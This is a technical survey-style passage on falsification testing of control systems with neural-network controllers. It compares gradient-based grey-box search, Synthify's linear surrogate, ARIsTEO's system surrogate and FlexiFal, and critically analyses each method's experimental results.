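The toy fuel controller's input was a single number, so the gradient was the slope of a curve. In most real tests the input is a signal, so the tester needs to know how each part of it affects the worst moment of the run. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) calculate these effects from one simulation at a time in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*.

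1. Simulate the system with the current input $w(t)$. Find the critical time $t_*$, when the run comes closest to a violation, and the nearest point $z_*$ where a violation would begin.
2. Linearise the closed loop at sampled moments of the run, which means approximating it there by $\dot{x} = A(t)\,x + B(t)\,w$. The matrix $A$ describes how the state $x$ affects its own rate of change, and $B$ describes how the input affects it.
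3. Start from the remaining distance, $\lambda(t_*) = x(t_*) - z_*$, and calculate $\lambda$ backwards in time using $\dot{\lambda} = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda$.
4. Change the whole input signal at once, with step size $h$, and cut off any values outside the allowed range:

$$w_{new}(t) = w(t) - h\,B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t)$$

If the robustness value falls, the search increases $h$ and repeats the procedure from the new input. If it doesn't, the search tries a smaller step.

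Suppose an error $x$ must stay below 5, responds to the input as $\dot{x} = -0.5x + w$, and peaks at 3 at time $t_*$. Then $\lambda(t_*) = 3 - 5 = -2$, and $\lambda$ is −0.74 two seconds earlier and −0.27 four seconds earlier. With $h = 0.1$, the update raises the input by 0.2 at $t_*$, by 0.07 two seconds earlier and by 0.03 four seconds earlier. Later changes matter more because the effect of an input on this plant fades over time.

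The advantage of the backward calculation over black-box search grows with the number of values to choose. If 175 numbers define the input, as in one competition entry for the steam condenser, estimating the slopes by changing each number separately takes 175 extra simulations. The backward calculation gives all 175 slopes from one simulation and its linearisations.

### The steam condenser experiment

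Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on the condenser with a recurrent network trained to imitate a well-known controller. Starting from a constant steam flow of 4, the gradient search lowered the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003. It came similarly close from constant flows of 3.99 and 4.01, but never found a violation. This may be because the update aims for the boundary $z_*$, and a run that only just reaches the boundary still satisfies the requirement. On a small nonlinear system with a five-layer network, the gradient search did cross the boundary, but by less than a millionth.

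They therefore combined the gradient search with a global search. They switch from random sampling to the gradient search after 50 samples in a row without improvement, and from simulated annealing after 30. The table shows the results of 50 runs of each method on the condenser, with a limit of 60 seconds per run.

| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling + gradients | Simulated annealing + gradients |
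|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Average lowest robustness value | 0.084 | 0.050 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Average time (s) | over 60 | over 60 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

The black-box searches clearly missed a failure. Limiting the runs by time was fair, because linearisation makes each simulation with gradients take roughly twice as long. But simulated annealing got closer to a violation than random sampling did with the same number of simulations, so the robustness value provided some guidance on this network.

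One weakness of the comparison is that the gradient search can change the input at every moment, whereas S-TaLiRo's random sampling and annealing normally set it at a limited number of control points. Yaghoubi and Fainekos don't report how many control points they used. If the condenser fails only for inputs with fine variations over time, part of the gradient search's advantage comes from its larger choice of inputs. The right baseline would give random sampling the same choice, though that probably wouldn't be enough to find the failures, because rapid random changes largely cancel out in a slow plant.

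S-TaLiRo's perfect score on the condenser in the 2020 competition also took 62 simulations on average. The two results probably come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Both systems in the paper have neural controllers, so the results don't show whether gradients would help as much on a logic-driven one. But nothing in the method is specific to networks. It linearises the whole loop and doesn't need to know the network's architecture. Yaghoubi and Fainekos build on earlier gradient searches for nonlinear systems without networks. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, notes that the method considers the building blocks of the whole system instead of only the network. The review criticises the lack of a comparison with an earlier grey-box method that analyses the machine-learning component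 separately, which could have shown how much knowledge of the network adds by itself.

### Jumps and closed simulators

The derivation requires a smooth closed loop, so it covers tanh networks but not ReLU networks or plants that switch between modes. On the toy threshold fuel controller, $B$ is zero at a throttle opening of 40, so the update doesn't change the input. In a plant with gears, changing the throttle also changes when the gear shifts, and linearising the system before and after the shift doesn't capture that effect.

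Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest using techniques from earlier work on hybrid systems to extend the method to ReLU networks and switching systems. ReLU networks are the easier case because they have corners but no jumps, so the gradient exists almost everywhere and may be good enough in practice. A jump in the plant can leave the search with no useful gradient, whichever kind of controller is used.

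A tester who has only a simulator can estimate the linearisations numerically by slightly changing the states and inputs and observing the effect. The simulator must let the tester set the state, which for the condenser means five plant states and six values in the network's memory. A simulator that only accepts an input signal and returns a recording wouldn't work. Yaghoubi and Fainekos recommend MATLAB's analytical method instead, which linearises a Simulink model block by block and is faster and more accurate.

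Larger networks don't necessarily cause trouble, because the work of linearisation grows in proportion to the number of layers if the added layers have no memory. Adding memory increases the work more, since the size of the matrices grows with the square of the number of states.

### Replacing the network with a formula

Synthify, the tool presented in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It replaces the network with one or a few linear formulas during the search. In one test system, a network of 750 neurons steers a car, and Synthify's replacement for it was

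$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

where $\eta$ is the angle between the car and the road, $d$ is the distance from the centre line and $\delta$ is the steering command.

Synthify finds the coefficients with an evolution strategy. It creates 50 variants of the formula by adding random noise to the coefficients, measures how closely each variant's output matches the network's, and moves the coefficients towards the better variants. Simulated annealing then searches for a violation while the formula controls the car. Synthify repeats any failing run with the network and reports it only if the network fails too. If the network passes, Synthify uses that run to make the formula more like the network.

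Most of the test systems have several safety requirements. For example, the car's angle must stay within 90 degrees and its distance from the centre line below 2 metres, which makes four requirements when left and right count separately. A search on all four together tends to keep finding violations of the one that is easiest to violate. Synthify therefore picks one requirement at a time, using an ε-greedy strategy. With probability 0.9 it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the requirement with the lowest robustness value so far.

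The experiment used eight systems with DDPG networks of 440 to 1,200 neurons. It excluded seven others from the same collection because earlier experiments had found no violations in them. The baseline was Ψ-TaLiRo with simulated annealing. One budget was 50 trials, each a full annealing run of up to 100 iterations, and the other was ten minutes. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| System | Successful trials, Ψ-TaLiRo | Successful trials, Synthify | Violations in 10 minutes, Ψ-TaLiRo | Violations in 10 minutes, Synthify |
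|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8 | 561.1 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 82.4 | 177.1 |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 90.1 | 470.7 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 100% | 59.9 | 150.9 |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 100% | 5.7 | 626.6 |
| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | 0 | 23.9 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | 0 | 159.3 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 100% | 0 | 472.0 |

Synthify's reported success rate was 83.5% higher on average than the ordinary search's, but almost all of that gain came from the last four systems. On the other four, the ordinary search already succeeded in at least 96% of trials, and Synthify's main advantage was speed.

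Faster simulation is enough to explain Synthify's gain over Ψ-TaLiRo on the self-driving car. Running the network took 79% of Ψ-TaLiRo's time there, so a controller that took no time to run would make the search at most 4.7 times as fast. Synthify's gains were within that limit, as it completed its 50 trials three times as fast and found 2.5 times as many violations in ten minutes.

### Why the formula was easier to search

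Speed can't explain the higher success rates on the last four systems, because a faster simulation doesn't give a trial more iterations. The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of Synthify one at a time, gives a better idea of the cause.

| Version | Successful trials | Share of requirements violated |
|---|---|---|
| Full Synthify | 100% | 83.9% |
| Without improving the formula after false alarms | 87.5% | 71.4% |
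| Without the formula | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Without picking one requirement at a time | 100% | 46.0% |

Without the formula, Synthify succeeded about as often as Ψ-TaLiRo, whose average was 54.5%. With even an unimproved formula, Synthify's success rate rose to 87.5%. The plants and the search algorithm were the same, and the real networks failed on the inputs that Synthify reported. This is some of the best evidence that a network can make a search miss failures that it would find with a simpler controller.

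The paper doesn't examine how the formula helps, and the pendulum result is puzzling. Synthify uses a failing input to initialise the system, so the search apparently chooses a starting state, which for the pendulum is only an angle and a speed. Ψ-TaLiRo found no failures in 500 annealing runs over the ten repetitions. If each run began at an independent random state, then by the $3/n$ rule less than about 0.6% of starting states fail. Yet Synthify found a failing state in every trial, with only 4.4 false alarms per 50 trials. It did so even though the formula's output differed from the network's by 14% of its range on average.

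One possible explanation is that the failing states lie at the edge of the allowed range. The robustness value might fall steadily towards that edge with the formula, but have flat stretches or local minima with the network. In that case, a search that starts with extreme values, as Breach does, might find a failure by trying only the pendulum's four corner states, without using the formula. Plotting the robustness value over the two starting values, once with each controller, would test this explanation.

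Network size doesn't seem to explain the difference. With larger networks for three of the plants, Ψ-TaLiRo's success rate fell from 99.8% to 17.6% on the cart, but rose from 96.2% to 100% on the self-driving car. It stayed at zero on the pendulum.

How the search chooses requirements matters less than the paper suggests. In the tuning runs, the search found violations of 93.3% of the requirements when it chose at random with probability 0.9, and 83.3% when it always chose at random. But the main experiment, which also used 0.9, reached only 83.9%. So most of the benefit probably comes from searching on one requirement at a time, which would work just as well on a PID controller.

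The formula might also be useful for logic-driven controllers. In Song and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment, the MPC controller took far longer to simulate than a network, so replacing MPC with a linear formula could save even more time than replacing a network. Replacing a simple PID controller would save almost no time, because it is already close to a linear formula.

### Stand-ins for the whole system

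*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) presents ARIsTEO, which replaces both the controller and the plant with a surrogate. ARIsTEO runs the real model once, fits the surrogate to the recording, and uses S-TaLiRo to search for a violation on the surrogate. It then runs the real model on the input it found. If that run passes, ARIsTEO adds the recording to its data and refits the surrogate.

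The surrogate can be very simple. According to Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO's 2026 competition entry used the same linear form for all the benchmarks, whether their controllers were neural or logic-driven. For one input $u$ and one output $y$, the settings they list give

$$y(t) = a_1\,y(t-1) + a_2\,y(t-2) + b_1\,u(t-2) + b_2\,u(t-3)$$

where time is counted in samples. Four fitted numbers then replace the entire system, and the tool doesn't need to know where the controller ends and the plant begins.

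The 2019 experiment compared ARIsTEO with ordinary S-TaLiRo on five models, including a car transmission and an engine's fuel control. Engineers had built all five by hand, and the paper describes none of them as having a neural controller. ARIsTEO ran for only 5 to 15 iterations and S-TaLiRo for only 7 to 19 simulations. The paper matched these numbers using timings from a slow satellite model, giving S-TaLiRo more simulations to make up for the extra time ARIsTEO spends on its surrogate.

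| Model | Successful runs, ARIsTEO | Successful runs, S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 85–100% | 4–13% |
| Fuel control | 100% | 73–95% |
| Health-care controller | 13–40% | 4–21% |
| Two smart-home models | 0–13% | 2–10% |

On the transmission, which has no neural controller, ARIsTEO's gain is as large as any of Synthify's. The likely reason is that seven simulations are very few, and a surrogate allows many more guesses for each real simulation. If researchers had seen the same gain on a network, they could easily have concluded that ordinary falsification doesn't work on networks. The gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose ARIsTEO's surrogate from 35 candidates by testing them on the same five models.

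A surrogate is most useful when each simulation is very slow. The satellite model simulates a full day, and the satellite must stay within 2 degrees of its target direction. ARIsTEO found violations in about four hours, while S-TaLiRo found none of the two more critical kinds in the same time. But S-TaLiRo averaged about 2.3 hours per simulation in the timing tests, so it had barely started searching. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence of how well S-TaLiRo searches.

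### Attacking a logic-driven system as if it were a network

FlexiFal, from *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applies a method designed for neural networks to systems that mostly have none. One version trains a ReLU network to predict the whole system's state from its starting state, the input and the time. It then tests this stand-in with network verification tools or adversarial attacks, which are algorithms for finding small input changes that make a network give a wrong output. Because the stand-in is a ReLU network, it has usable gradients even if the original system jumps between modes.

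The other version trains a decision tree to predict the robustness value from the input numbers. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "the first throttle value is above 80 and the first brake value is below 30". FlexiFal picks the path with the lowest prediction and simulates random inputs that meet its conditions. If necessary, it retrains the tree on the results.

The decision tree found violations of 33 of 37 requirements, and the network found violations of 14. Part of this difference is because the network version only supports requirements about reaching an unsafe state, but it still found no violations for ten of the 24 requirements it could handle. In the F-16 model, the tree needed 400 simulations to find the first violation and found 50 violations with 500 simulations.

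The network version looks faster on some systems only because the reported search times exclude training. On one requirement for the line of cars, an attack found a possible violation in 0.1 seconds, and the tool took another 24 seconds to check it. But generating the training data had taken 12 minutes, and training the network had taken about 40 more. The decision tree took 95 seconds in total. The paper argues that one trained network can be used for many requirements. This is reasonable if an engineer keeps testing the same design, but changing the controller would make the network out of date.

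None of FlexiFal's test systems pairs a neural controller with a plant. The closest are five synthetic models in which a recurrent network replaces the whole system. The tree found violations in three of them, but took 34 minutes on SB4 and 54 on SB1, compared with nine minutes or less for every logic-driven requirement it falsified. Part of the difference may be that violations are rare, since 2,000 random simulations of SB4 found none. Rarity doesn't explain all of it, because 2,000 random simulations also found no violations of a cruise-control requirement that the tree falsified in under two seconds.

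### Separating the causes of the gains

None of the four papers ran its method on both a logic-driven controller and a neural controller for the same plant.

| Method | Controllers tested in the paper | Limit on the search | What it needs from the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Neural | 60 seconds | Derivatives of the closed loop |
| Synthify | Neural | 50 annealing runs, or 10 minutes | Inputs and outputs |
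| ARIsTEO | No neural controllers described | Simulations, matched by estimated time | Nothing separate from the system |
| FlexiFal | Logic-driven, plus network models of whole systems | One hour | Nothing separate from the system |

Whether a search is limited by time or by the number of simulations of the real system affects which method looks better. A stand-in's speed is an advantage under a time limit but not under a simulation limit, which also leaves out the time spent training the stand-in. Researchers therefore need to report the search time, the number of simulations and the training time.

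The cruise controllers that Lyu and colleagues used for fault localisation would make a good test, because the networks imitate the original controller and should behave similarly on the same plant. A researcher could run simulated annealing on the original and the networks, first directly and then with a linear formula in place of the controller, and confirm all violations on the controller being tested. If the formula raised the success rate equally for both, it would be a better way to search in general. If it helped only with the networks, their effect on the scores would be the likely reason for the improvement. Adding gradients to the annealing search would test the other adaptation in the same way, though the original controller's mode switches would be an especially hard case.
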